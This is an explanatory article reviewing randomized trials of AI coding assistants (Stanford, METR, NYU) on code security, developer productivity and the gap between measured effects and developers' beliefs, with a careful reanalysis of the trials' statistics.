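# Randomized trials of AI coding assistants: code security, productivity and what developers believe about both

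## What the trials measure and how they are designed

In an experiment at Stanford University, programmers who had an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than those without one on four of five tasks, but rated it as more secure (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*). In a trial by the research institute METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed that it had saved them 20% of their time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

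An AI coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to suggest, write or edit code at a programmer's request. Both results come from randomized trials, experiments in which researchers randomly assign the assistant to some participants or tasks. In both trials, the researchers measured the work and asked the participants about it, and the participants' answers contradicted the measurements. How strong this mismatch is as evidence depends on what the researchers measured and what they compared it with.

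### From completing lines to carrying out tasks

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, released its assistant Copilot in June 2021. GitHub did not publish the details of how the tool worked, so Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, pieced them together from the documentation. As the programmer typed, Copilot scanned the program, uploaded some of its lines and the cursor position, and offered one or more continuations. The programmer could accept one or keep typing. Copilot ran on Codex, a language model that OpenAI made by further training GPT-3 on code from GitHub. Such a model produces the most likely continuation, which is not necessarily the best one, so it tends to suggest unsafe code where public code is often unsafe.

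The Stanford participants also worked with Codex, but they typed requests into a side window and copied what they wanted into their own program. By early 2025 the METR developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and a coding agent. The agent can search a project's files, edit them, run commands, ask the user for details and correct its own errors without constant input. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes agents in general as software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with limited human oversight, and includes software engineering among the fields adopting them.

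A programmer can read a one-line suggestion in a second or two. An agent may change several files at once, and the programmer then spends time that used to go into typing on prompting, waiting and checking whether the changes are right. Results from a trial of one kind of tool may therefore be of little use in judging the other, so the date of a trial matters almost as much as its size.

### Why testing the model alone is not enough

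The early security research did not involve programmers. Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each stopping where a natural, working continuation could contain a known weakness. SQL injection is a typical case. When a program has to look up a name that a visitor has typed in, the quick way is to paste the text straight into the database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then make the database run it.

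The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each program and discarded those with serious syntax errors, which left 1,689 programs. They checked each one only for the weakness its scenario targeted. Where possible, they used CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known patterns of error, and otherwise they read the code themselves. About 40% of the programs contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Copilot's top-ranked suggestions were only slightly less likely to be vulnerable than the rest.

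The 40% figure describes code that no programmer had accepted, edited or thrown away. The researchers had picked situations in which something could go wrong, and they acknowledge that the scenarios are artificial and that real code is messier. Programmers may catch the flaws, but they may also phrase their requests in ways that produce worse code than the test prompts did, or stop reading the documentation that would have warned them. Perry and colleagues say they ran a study with people partly because a small set of synthetic prompts reveals little about human developers in realistic settings.

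The figure also lacks a baseline, because the experiment did not record how often programmers without Copilot leave vulnerabilities in such code. A comparison can reverse the conclusion. Lobentanzer cites research in which Copilot reproduced known vulnerable patterns about a third of the time and still did better than developers without it.

The results of such tests also go out of date quickly. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part of the experiment on a newer version of Copilot and found that the share of vulnerable programs had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25% according to its abstract, or from 35.35% to 25.06% according to its introduction. In one scenario, though, which involved rebuilding program objects from untrusted data, the number of vulnerable programs rose from 5 out of 19 to 17 out of 22.

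*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) is closer to real use because it examines Copilot code that people chose to keep in their GitHub projects. The study does not show what the same people would have written without Copilot. Finding that out requires an experiment with a comparison group.

### Random assignment

If a company's developers who use an assistant finish their work sooner than those who don't, the assistant may be the cause, but it is equally possible that the faster developers were the first to try it or that people tend to use it on easy jobs. Researchers call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in one group differ systematically from those in the other. When the assistant is assigned at random, developers' speed and experience and the difficulty of the job can't influence the assignment, and with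 enough assignments such differences average out.

The unit of randomization is whatever is randomly assigned to a condition. In the Stanford study, it was the person. Of the 47 participants, 33 had the assistant and 14 did not, because the researchers also wanted to observe how people used the tool. Participants are independent as long as they do not talk to one another, so each one counts as a separate piece of evidence. But there are few of them, and they vary a great deal. The Stanford sample ranged from early undergraduates to professionals with decades of practice, and in a group of 14, each person accounts for 7 percentage points of any result.

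METR randomized tasks rather than people. Its 16 developers listed 246 pieces of real work on their own projects, and in nearly all cases METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. This design yields far more data from the same number of people. It also removes the largest source of noise, differences between developers, because it compares each developer's work with other work by the same developer. But the sample is still only 16 people, and if they happen to be unusual, more tasks from them will not help. Each developer also moves back and forth between the conditions and could save the tasks without AI for the hours when they are most awake. METR let its developers choose the order of their tasks after the coin flips and could not rule out some bias from that.

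Both trials randomly assigned access to AI rather than use of it. A METR developer who was allowed to use AI on a task could still decide against it, and a Stanford participant with the assistant could ignore it. The results therefore describe what happens when people may use the tool as they choose, which is probably what an employer wants to know. They understate or overstate the effect of actual use to the extent that people with access leave the tool alone. Someone in the comparison condition could also secretly use a chatbot.

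Trials of AI coding assistants cannot be blind in the way drug trials can. In a drug trial, the comparison group takes a dummy pill, so neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug. But a programmer notices within seconds whether a tool writes code. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such experiments, acknowledges this and recommends ways to reduce the resulting bias, such as giving the comparison group the same interface with the AI features switched off and hiding from graders which condition each output came from. Participants still know whether they have the AI. This may affect how hard they work, and is likely to have a greater effect on what they say about the tool afterwards, since someone who expects an assistant to help can answer from that expectation.

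### Measuring time, output and security

Several trials of productivity count output, such as lines of code, or pull requests, which are proposed changes that a programmer submits to a shared project. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise these counts without anyone getting more done, because it may produce wordier code or lead people to cut the same work into smaller pieces. They fixed the tasks before the coin flip and measured how long each one took. Their measure is the change in completion time:

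S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative value means that work went faster. Speed is the inverse of time, so the relative speed is 1 ÷ (1 + S). Taking 20% less time means working at 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25 times the speed, and taking 19% more time means working at 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84 times the speed. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the METR developers' estimate corresponds to 80 minutes with AI, and the measured result to 119. Many writers state the gain from AI as a multiple of speed, or uplift. An uplift of 2× corresponds to a change in completion time of −50%. Both newspapers and research papers mix the two scales. Becker and colleagues use "speedup" for a percentage of time, and admit in a footnote that the word strictly refers to a rate.

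Someone has to read the code to judge its security, which can't be timed the way task completion can. Because two readers may disagree, the Stanford researchers had two people classify every answer and reported how well they agreed.

The estimate from a trial with a few dozen people would differ somewhat if other people had taken part. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with the data; over many repetitions of a trial, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In a trial of AI note-taking tools among 238 physicians that Lobentanzer reviews, one tool cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5%, with an interval from a 17.2% reduction to a 1.8% reduction. Another tool cut it by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so the data for that tool are compatible with a modest reduction, no effect or a modest increase.

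A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect. It is often misread as the probability that the assistant has no effect. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 counts as significant, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI and treats p-values as a graded scale of evidence.

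Testing many hypotheses makes false alarms more likely. If a tool has no effect, five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value under 0.05. The Stanford researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. Their thresholds ranged from 0.01 for the smallest of five p-values to 0.05 for the largest. One of their comparisons had a p-value of 0.018, which would be significant on its own but is not after the correction.

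### Four kinds of self-report

A self-report is anything that participants state about their own work. The trials rely on four kinds, which require participants to know very different things.

Logged durations require the least from developers, who only have to time their work and report it honestly. In the METR trial, developers recorded how long each task took, and screen recordings provided a check for many tasks. The trial's main measurement is therefore self-reported, but of a kind that others can verify.

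The developers in METR's trial predicted how long each task would take with AI and how long without. They made both predictions before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so the result could not influence their estimates. Because they did each task only once, only one of the two predictions could be compared with the actual time.

Ratings of quality can be checked against the code itself. The Stanford participants rated how secure they thought each of their answers was, and an expert can inspect the same code. The programmer may find it hard to judge, though, because insecure code usually runs without errors. For example, a page with an SQL injection flaw works normally for visitors who type ordinary names.

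A participant's effect estimate is a claim about what the tool changed, such as the METR developers' belief that AI had saved them 20% of their time. It depends on how long the work would have taken without the tool, which nobody observed. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug with an assistant in 60 minutes and says it saved her 20% of the time. She is right if the bug would have taken her 75 minutes alone. If it would have taken 50, she took 20% longer with the assistant. Her log would show 60 minutes in both cases. She cannot repeat the fix without the assistant, because she now knows the solution, so the 75 minutes are a guess. The guess may be informed if she has fixed hundreds of similar bugs, but it may also reflect how little effort the hour seemed to take or what her colleagues say about the tool.

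The trial doesn't measure the missing time for Ana's bug either. Instead, it randomly assigns a large batch of bugs to be fixed with or without the assistant, and uses the average time without it to estimate how long the other bugs would have taken without it. Ana has only a handful of recent tasks, which differ in difficulty. If she has been choosing when to use the assistant, her comparison also has a selection effect.

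The perception gap is the difference between the effect participants believe the tool had and the effect the trial measured. METR's developers believed the tool had reduced their completion time by 20%, but the trial measured a 19% increase, a gap of 39 percentage points. The Stanford study doesn't provide a comparable figure because its participants rated their own answers but did not estimate how secure those answers would have been without the assistant. The mismatch appears only when the groups with and without the assistant are compared.

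## The Stanford experiment: less secure code, rated as more secure

Perry and colleagues released the first version of their paper in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. They released the latest version in December 2023, after presenting the paper at CCS, a large computer security conference. They described it as the first large-scale user study of how people use an AI assistant for security-related programming. The study had 47 participants, which was large only compared with other studies at the time. Some of the comparisons behind its main result involve only a handful of people, and the statistics don't fully support the abstract's claim that participants with the assistant wrote "significantly" less secure code.

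### Participants and procedure

The researchers screened applicants by showing them a short program that reverses text and asking what it returns for "hello world". Of the 47 people who took part, 40 were students, including 31 undergraduates. The paper lists every participant's background, so readers can compare the two groups. Ten of the 33 people with the assistant (30%) and 4 of the 14 without it (29%) had taken a security class. The groups differed more in programming experience, with a median of 4 years with the assistant and 6 years without it, although the two most experienced participants, with 44 and 48 years, both had the assistant. Chance easily produces such differences in small groups, and the researchers adjusted for years of programming, security classes and student status in their statistical models.

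All participants worked in an interface that the researchers built partly to see exactly what each person asked the assistant for. Everyone could also search the web for example code and library documentation, so the study compares an assistant plus the web with the web alone. Participants with the assistant could change two of the model's settings in its side window. Most commercial assistants hide these settings and automatically add parts of the user's project to the request.

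The participants worked on six tasks, and the researchers analysed five. Three of those were in Python, one in JavaScript and one in C. Only one task description stated a security requirement, and the researchers told the participants afterwards that they planned to look for security mistakes. The setup resembles ordinary programming, where feature requests rarely mention attackers. It also means some of the mistakes may reflect inattention to security rather than a lack of knowledge.

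The two raters judged whether each answer worked and whether it was secure. Perry and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. For security, kappa ranged from 0.68 on the signing task to 0.88 on the directory task. When the raters disagreed, three of the researchers met and decided by majority. Two researchers also watched all the screen recordings and noted whether each mistake came from the AI, the internet or the participant. They acknowledge that these judgments are somewhat subjective.

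### The five tasks

The table below converts the paper's percentages into numbers of participants. In each cell, the first number is for the 33 participants who had the assistant and the second is for the 14 who did not. "Partly secure" covers answers with less serious flaws, and "no verdict" covers answers that were blank, did not run or could not be assessed.

| Task | Secure | Partly secure | Insecure | No verdict |
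|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (Python) | 7 / 6 | 5 / 4 | 17 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Signing (Python) | 1 / 3 | 20 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 2 |
| Restricted directory (Python) | 4 / 4 | 4 / 1 | 24 / 7 | 1 / 2 |
| Database entry (JavaScript) | 12 / 7 | – | 12 / 3 | 9 / 4 |
| Number formatting (C) | 7 / 2 | 10 / 4 | 11 / 6 | 5 / 2 |

In the encryption task, participants had to write one function that encrypts a text and another that decrypts it with the same secret key, called a symmetric key. Good encryption hides the content and also reveals tampering, using a short authentication tag computed from the encrypted message and the key. If the recipient recomputes the tag and gets a different result, someone has altered the message. The raters classified an answer without this check as partly secure, and an answer with a trivial cipher as insecure.

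This task produced the largest difference. With the assistant, 52% of participants wrote insecure code, compared with 14% without it. Participants with the assistant were also less often correct (67% against 79%), and many of them used trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. In one example from Perry and colleagues, the prompt repeated the task description word for word, and the model returned a program that combines each character of the message with a character of the key, repeating the key when it runs out. The program encrypts and decrypts without errors, but codebreakers have known how to break repeating-key ciphers since the nineteenth century.

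Some of the AI's answers were much better but still flawed. The AI gave participant 1010 a program that used AES, a standard cipher, in a mode that produces an authentication tag. The program returned the encrypted text without the tag, and the participant submitted it that way. According to the list of participants, this person had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class.

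In the signing task, participants had to sign a message with a given key. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The task used ECDSA, a signature method that uses a new random number for each signature. An attacker who can guess that number can calculate the secret key from the signature and then forge other signatures.

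Only 3% of the participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 21% of those without it. Perry and colleagues report that more than 60% of the AI group used a library with unsafe randomness, although its documentation contains security warnings. Participants without the assistant visited the documentation, while the AI group relied on the assistant. Participant 1008, who had 44 years of experience, received code that failed because an import statement was missing. The participant worked out from the error message which library to import, wrote tests to check that the signatures were correct, and submitted the code once it passed. The tests could not reveal the unsafe randomness, because a signature made with a guessable number is still valid.

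The percentages for secure signatures correspond to one person with the assistant and three without. Most of the other answers in both groups had the same flaw and counted as partly secure (61% with the assistant, 64% without). The groups differed more in how many answers the raters could not classify (the last column of the table), with 12 of 33 among people with the assistant and 2 of 14 among those without it.

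The third task was to write a function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside a directory called "/safedir". The obvious check, whether the path starts with "/safedir", isn't enough because ".." in a path means "go up one level", so a path can start with "/safedir" and lead somewhere else. A path inside the directory can also lead out of it through a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location. A secure function first works out where the path ends up, then checks whether that place is inside the directory.

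Perry and colleagues rated 12% of the answers written with the assistant as secure, compared with 29% of those written without it. The assistant's code typically checked only the beginning of the path. Participant 1004 asked for a function that opens a file, then told the assistant not to open files outside the directory, and accepted a check that only looked secure. But seven of the 14 people without the assistant also wrote insecure code, so the task was hard for both groups.

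In the database task, participants wrote a function that adds a student's name and age to a table. Such a function is vulnerable to SQL injection if the database can mistake the input for part of the command. Prepared statements prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, but the assistant often wrote code that combined them. Participant 1042 asked it for a function that would add the inputs to the table, received one with this flaw and copied it. According to the paper's main text, 36% of answers were vulnerable and 36% secure with the assistant, compared with 7% vulnerable and 50% secure without it. The 7% figure would mean one vulnerable answer in the comparison group, but the table above lists three.

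The last task was to write C code that turns a whole number into text with commas, so that 7000000 becomes "7,000,000". This is difficult because C leaves programmers to manage memory and the limits of numbers themselves. A standard integer in C runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Programs often handle a negative number by flipping its sign, but the lowest number has no positive counterpart in this range, so flipping it gives a wrong result, an error called an integer overflow.

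The assistant did no clear harm on the C task, where 33% of answers were insecure with it and 43% without it. The model was poor at C and often answered in JavaScript or Go, and no one copied its output directly. Participant 1045 got a working solution by adding "function in c" and then "with commas" to the request. That code had an overflow and reserved too little memory for the text, and the participant's tests missed both problems. Some people solved an easier version of the task, for example by leaving out the commas, which gave them fewer chances to make a security mistake. Perry and colleagues note that a New York University study that used only a C task had similar results.

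Using the recordings, the researchers attributed most of the AI group's mistakes to the AI. On the directory task, for example, 73% of the group had a symlink mistake that came from the assistant and 15% had one that did not. For SQL injection, the figures were 30% and 6%. In all twelve categories of mistake, the AI accounted for at least as many mistakes as the participants did. These figures show where the flaws came from, but they don't measure the assistant's effect. Someone who copied a faulty path check from the AI might have written the same check alone, as several people in the comparison group evidently did.

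### How strong the statistical evidence is

According to the paper's abstract, participants with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". Stanford's electrical engineering department repeated the phrase in a January 2023 news item. The abstract that Perry and colleagues submitted to a 2023 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML has the same sentence without "significantly".

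The most direct test of the general claim is a logistic regression on all five tasks together. It estimates how the odds of a secure answer (the number of secure answers divided by the number of insecure ones) change with each factor while the others stay the same. The coefficient for having the assistant is −0.63, with a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

A coefficient of −0.63 means the assistant multiplied the odds of a secure answer by about 0.53. If half the answers were secure without it, about 35% would be secure with it. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.28 to 1.02, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop to about 22% to no effect. The interval may also be too narrow, because ordinary logistic regression treats every answer as independent. Each participant gave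 several answers, and someone who knows little about security is likely to do badly on more than one task.

In the same regression, not having taken a security class has a coefficient of −0.65, almost exactly the same as having the assistant. The researchers did not assign security classes at random, so the class coefficient shows only an association, but the comparison suggests that the assistant's estimated effect would matter in practice if it were real.

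Perry and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each task. None of the five group effects is significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction, though encryption comes closest with a p-value of 0.018. The other p-values are 0.17 for signing, 0.25 for C, 0.28 for the database and 0.56 for the directory, and the C coefficient favours the assistant.

The p-values below 0.05 in the paper's text come from separate chi-squared tests of particular flaws or ratings, such as trivial ciphers (0.018) and mistakes with symlinks (0.019). The researchers did not describe any correction for these tests. Applied to the twelve categories of mistake in the paper's table, the correction used for the regressions would start with a threshold of about 0.004.

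The chi-squared test also relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when the expected numbers are small. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible ways of dividing the results between the groups. In the SQL case, 12 of 33 people with the assistant and, according to the paper's text, 1 of 14 without it wrote vulnerable code. The test assumes that these 13 people would have written vulnerable code in either group, and that chance alone decided which 14 of the 47 participants had no assistant. Under that assumption, the probability that at most one of the 13 would be among those 14 is 3.9%. A two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely, here seven or more of the 13. These add 3.3%, so the p-value is 0.072, compared with 0.041 in the paper.

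The next table compares the two tests. The Fisher values are new calculations from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Result | With assistant | Without | p in the paper | p by Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption | 17 of 33 | 2 of 14 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Secure signature | 1 of 33 | 3 of 14 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
| SQL injection, figures in the text | 12 of 33 | 1 of 14 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
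| SQL injection, figures in the results table | 12 of 33 | 3 of 14 | – | 0.50 |

Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, and some statisticians would prefer a less strict one. The difference between p-values of 0.04 and 0.07 should not change anyone's mind about whether the assistant causes SQL injection. It matters more whether the comparison group had one vulnerable answer or three, because with three there is almost no evidence that it does.

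In the paper's text, 50% of the comparison group (seven people) gave a secure answer and 7% (one person) gave a vulnerable one. Another four had no verdict, which leaves two of the 14 unaccounted for. Perry and colleagues' lecture slides put the secure share on this task at 64%, or nine people, which brings the total to 14. An earlier version of the paper also had a much larger coefficient for the SQL task, −2.09 instead of −0.88. A rough calculation from the slides' figures gives −2.12, and one from the table in the final paper gives −0.85. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reclassified two answers between versions and updated the table and the regression, but not the sentence with the 7% and the p-value. If so, the assistant's effect on SQL injection in this experiment is far less certain than the figures of 36% and 7% suggest.

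The claim about integer overflows is similarly weak. Perry and colleagues write that participants with the assistant were significantly more likely to introduce them, but give no p-value. According to their breakdown of mistakes, at most 6 of the 33 did. Even if no one in the comparison group had, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.16.

The researchers argue from the overall pattern as well as from single tests. Security was worse with the assistant on four of the five tasks and in the pooled estimate, and the recordings show people submitting flawed code they took from the assistant. The count of tasks adds little by itself, because if the assistant had no effect and each task were a coin flip, at least four of five would show less secure code 19% of the time. The recordings are more persuasive because they show a plausible mechanism, in which the model reproduced common but unsafe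 code and people who had it read less documentation. Together, the results make it more likely than not that this assistant reduced security for people like these. The best evidence comes from encryption, but the results don't establish the size of the effect.

The results also don't show whether the effect would occur among other programmers. Perry and colleagues point out that most participants were university students, and that professional developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code. Company tools may also suit a particular codebase better than a general model. The assistant's position on the screen or its response time may have changed how participants used it.

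### How secure the participants thought their code was

After the tasks, Perry and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with statements about each answer, including "I think I solved this task securely". Participants with the assistant also rated "I trusted the AI to produce secure code". A high number meant strong agreement.

On all five tasks, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it. This comparison includes everyone in each group, so random assignment protects it just as it protects the comparison of the code. On four of the tasks, the group with the assistant also had a lower share of secure answers. However, the paper gives no p-value or confidence interval for the difference in ratings, and with 14 people in the group without the assistant, one or two unusually modest participants could shift the average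 considerably.

Most of the paper's figures for this mismatch compare only people whose answers were insecure. On the encryption task, those with the assistant rated the security of their answers 3.5 on average, and those without it 2.0. Only two people without the assistant wrote insecure encryption, which weakens what otherwise looks like a more precise test of false confidence, since everyone compared was wrong.

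This comparison has another problem, which a larger sample would not solve. It selects people by whether they wrote insecure code, which the assistant may have influenced, and selecting by an outcome of the experiment can undo the benefit of random assignment. In a hypothetical trial, 100 programmers have an assistant and 100 do not. Each group has 50 experienced programmers, who always rate their work 4, and 50 beginners, who always rate it 2, so the assistant has no effect on anyone's confidence. Without the assistant, 20 beginners write insecure code, and their average rating is 2.0. With it, 40 beginners and 30 experienced programmers write insecure code, and their average rating is about 2.9. The people with the assistant appear more overconfident, but only because it led some confident people to make mistakes they would not otherwise have made.

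Something like this may have happened in the Stanford study, since half of the AI group but only a seventh of the comparison group wrote insecure encryption. It can't explain why the AI group as a whole gave higher ratings, because in the imaginary example the average rating of all 100 people is 3.0 in both groups. The whole-group ratings are therefore better evidence that the assistant raised people's confidence.

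Participants also rated how correct their answers were. Among people who answered incorrectly, those with the assistant gave their answers higher ratings, on average, than those without it on every task except the directory task. This comparison has the same selection problem because it includes only people who got the task wrong.

Within the AI group, people who trusted the assistant more wrote less secure code. On the directory task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. On the signing task, the averages were 3.53 and 1.0. These differences are large, but the 1.0 is the rating of the only person in the group who wrote a secure signature, and the 1.5 is the average for at most four people.

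The researchers did not assign trust at random, and they asked about it after the work was over, so the experiment cannot show that distrust makes people careful. People who know a lot about security may distrust the assistant and also write better code. Someone who spots a flaw in the model's answer will probably fix it and then report less trust because of it. In either case, telling people to trust the assistant less would not necessarily improve their code.

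The participants' comments partly explain why they trusted the assistant. One, who was very weak in JavaScript, assumed that it knew more. Another trusted the code because it used library functions, although the choice of library was the main problem in the signing task. A third was unsure what the key had to look like and wrote, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Perry and colleagues say this last comment shows how an assistant shifts the work from writing code to testing it, which is worrying if the programmer is not good at testing for vulnerabilities.

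Developers can also be overconfident without an AI assistant. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment with an almost identical question. None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, yet most participants in both groups were confident, and Copilot had no statistically significant effect on their ratings.

### Copying, editing and prompting

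Besides asking participants how much they trusted the assistant, the researchers measured how much of its code they used, including the share of its outputs they copied. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25.3% of the outputs and those with it copied 6.7%. For encryption, the figures were 22.4% and 9.2%. On the signing task, the rates were similar (15.0% and 16.7%), perhaps because noticing an unsafe source of random numbers takes more specialised knowledge than a general security class provides.

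Measuring copying misses cases where someone retypes the code or borrows only the idea, so Perry and colleagues' second measure was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. They compared each answer with the most similar output that the participant had received. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from that output, while the distance varied widely among partly secure and insecure answers. Heavy editing didn't guarantee security, but people rarely got a secure answer without it. This fits with the model's low rate of secure suggestions. If its code is usually flawed, a secure answer will usually be one that someone has changed.

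Participants with the assistant averaged 4.6 prompts per task. Nearly half of the changes from one prompt to the next were to a different kind of prompt, for example from a question to an instruction or a piece of code. People added information more often than they removed it. One participant asked how to print in C, then pasted in some code and asked the model to make it more secure. Participant 1036 repeatedly used the model's output as the next prompt and so kept returning to the same unsafe signing library. Perry and colleagues found that secure answers were less likely than insecure ones to come from prompts based on earlier output. Such a prompt already contains the model's choice of library, and the model is likely to continue with it.

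The participants could also change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. At 0, the default in the study, the model always outputs the most probable continuation, so repeating a request gives the same answer. At higher values, it sometimes outputs less probable continuations, and a user who repeats a request may get a program that uses a different library or cipher.

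Changing this setting went along with better security on four of the five tasks. For encryption, 70% of the people who left the temperature alone gave insecure answers, compared with 20% of those who changed it. On the directory task, the figures were 81% and 50%, and on the database task 47% and 20%. (On the signing task, both were 0%, because no answer fell into the raters' lowest category.)

Changing the temperature is easy, but it may not itself have made the code more secure. About half of the participants never changed it, and those who did may have been more skilled or more persistent. They may also have looked at more of the model's answers, giving them more chances to find a good one. The researchers mention the first explanation and leave open whether temperature itself has an effect. Testing that would require assigning the setting at random.

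Participants' native language may also have affected their results. Among those with the assistant, non-native English speakers were less likely to write secure encryption (p < 0.1) or correct code on the directory task (p < 0.05). There was no such difference in the comparison group, which would make sense if the obstacle were rephrasing requests to the assistant in English. But the comparison group had only 14 people, so a difference could easily have gone undetected, and the researchers only recommend studying the question with a larger sample.

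The paper's practical recommendations concern tools and libraries more than users. An assistant could detect that a request involves security and rephrase it before passing it to the model, or show warnings and suggest tests with the code. Cryptography libraries could use secure settings by default, so that a programmer who copies the shortest working example gets secure code.

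## Other security trials and why their results differ

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), an earlier New York University study that Perry and colleagues compare with their own C task, suggests the opposite of their result. It concluded that students with an AI assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. Later experiments with Copilot and Gemini found no significant effect on security.

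### The New York University trial

The researchers recruited 105 people, mostly through an operating systems class, an application security class and an online chat group for students, and randomly assigned each person to work with or without the assistant. Only 58 submitted code. The two groups of finishers look similar, with 17 undergraduates in one and 16 in the other, and about half of each group had never written this kind of program in C. But losing 47 people after random assignment is a weakness. If the assistant helped struggling students finish, the group with it would contain more weak programmers, and the comparison would be biased against the assistant.

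Participants had two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. The program stores the items in a linked list, where each record holds an item's name, price and quantity and the memory address of the next record. Participants had 11 functions to write, such as adding an item, swapping two items or saving the list to a file. C does not check whether an address is valid or whether text fits into the memory reserved for it, and the researchers deliberately made the task awkward so that people would have more chances to make mistakes.

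The assistant imitated Copilot and also ran on a Codex model. It suggested a short continuation whenever a student stopped typing for three quarters of a second. All participants could search the web and had been told that the researchers would analyse the security of their code.

Students with the assistant got more done. They submitted 226 functions that compiled (could be turned into a running program), and 124 of these passed the basic tests. Students without it submitted 169 that compiled, of which 92 passed. These totals add up the paper's figures for each of the 11 functions. Students without the assistant also wrote less code, an average of 248 lines against 281. Sandoval and colleagues found a consistent advantage for the assistant on their measures of functionality, but none of the differences was statistically significant, probably because individual students differed so much.

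### Counting the bugs

Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked each security flaw. This took 66 person-hours. They had tried automatic tools first, but these missed too many real flaws and reported too many false ones. They called a flaw severe if it was on a widely used list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses.

One student accepted a suggestion for the function that turns an item into text. The code worked and passed the basic tests, but it copied the item's name into a fixed amount of memory without checking the length, so a long enough name would overwrite adjacent memory. It also failed to check whether the address it received was valid. Both flaws are severe by the researchers' definition. Missing address checks were the most common kind of flaw in the study, because the task didn't guarantee that functions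 would receive valid addresses and nearly everyone forgot some of the checks.

The main measure was the number of bugs per line of code, calculated for each student and then averaged. The average was lower with the assistant whether the researchers counted all bugs or only severe ones, and whether they included every function that compiled or only those that passed the tests. The largest difference was 22%, for severe bugs in functions that passed.

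The advantage disappears when severe bugs are counted per function. According to the paper's totals, functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe bugs with the assistant and 2.09 without it, and functions that passed had 2.24 and 2.14. These totals don't match the rows they summarise. The rows add up to 1.96 and 1.81 for functions that compiled, and 2.11 and 2.13 for those that passed, so the groups are close either way.

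The measures can disagree because they treat long functions differently. If an assistant spreads the same work over more lines, the rate per line falls even though the program is no safer. The rate per line also gives every student equal weight, including those who finished only one or two functions. Neither rate reflects the total number of flaws. Students with the assistant completed more functions, so they each handed in about 15 severe bugs in code that compiled, compared with about 11 for the others. Whether the higher total is a harm depends on whether someone has to write the functions the other students didn't finish, since that person will add bugs too.

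### What the non-inferiority test shows

If an ordinary significance test finds no effect, the assistant may be harmless, or the study may be too small to detect the harm. With a non-inferiority test, a study can't succeed just because it is too small to detect harm. Drug researchers use this test to check that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. They start by assuming that the side effects exceed the limit, and reject that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

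Sandoval and colleagues set the limit, called the margin, at 10%. With μ₁ for the average rate of severe bugs per line with the assistant and μ₀ for the rate without it, the test compares two hypotheses:

Starting assumption: μ₁ > 1.10 × μ₀

Alternative: μ₁ < 1.10 × μ₀

If students without the assistant made 50 severe bugs per 1,000 lines, the researchers would tolerate up to 55 from students with it. They would start by assuming that the true rate with the assistant is higher than 55.

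For functions that compiled, the p-value was 0.04. If the assistant increased the rate by exactly 10%, a result at least this favourable to it would occur in about 4% of trials. For functions that also passed the tests, the p-value was 0.06. The researchers describe the results for severe bugs as significant, but only the 0.04 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result that narrowly missed the threshold covers code that passes its tests, where the researchers consider flaws more worrying because people are more likely to use that code.

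The 22% reduction isn't enough to rule out a 10% increase because the estimate is very imprecise. A rough calculation from the 22% and the p-value of 0.06, assuming normally distributed errors, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 60% fewer severe bugs per line to almost 20% more. By the same method, a margin of 20% instead of 10% would have produced a p-value of about 0.02, and a margin of 5% would have produced one of about 0.10.

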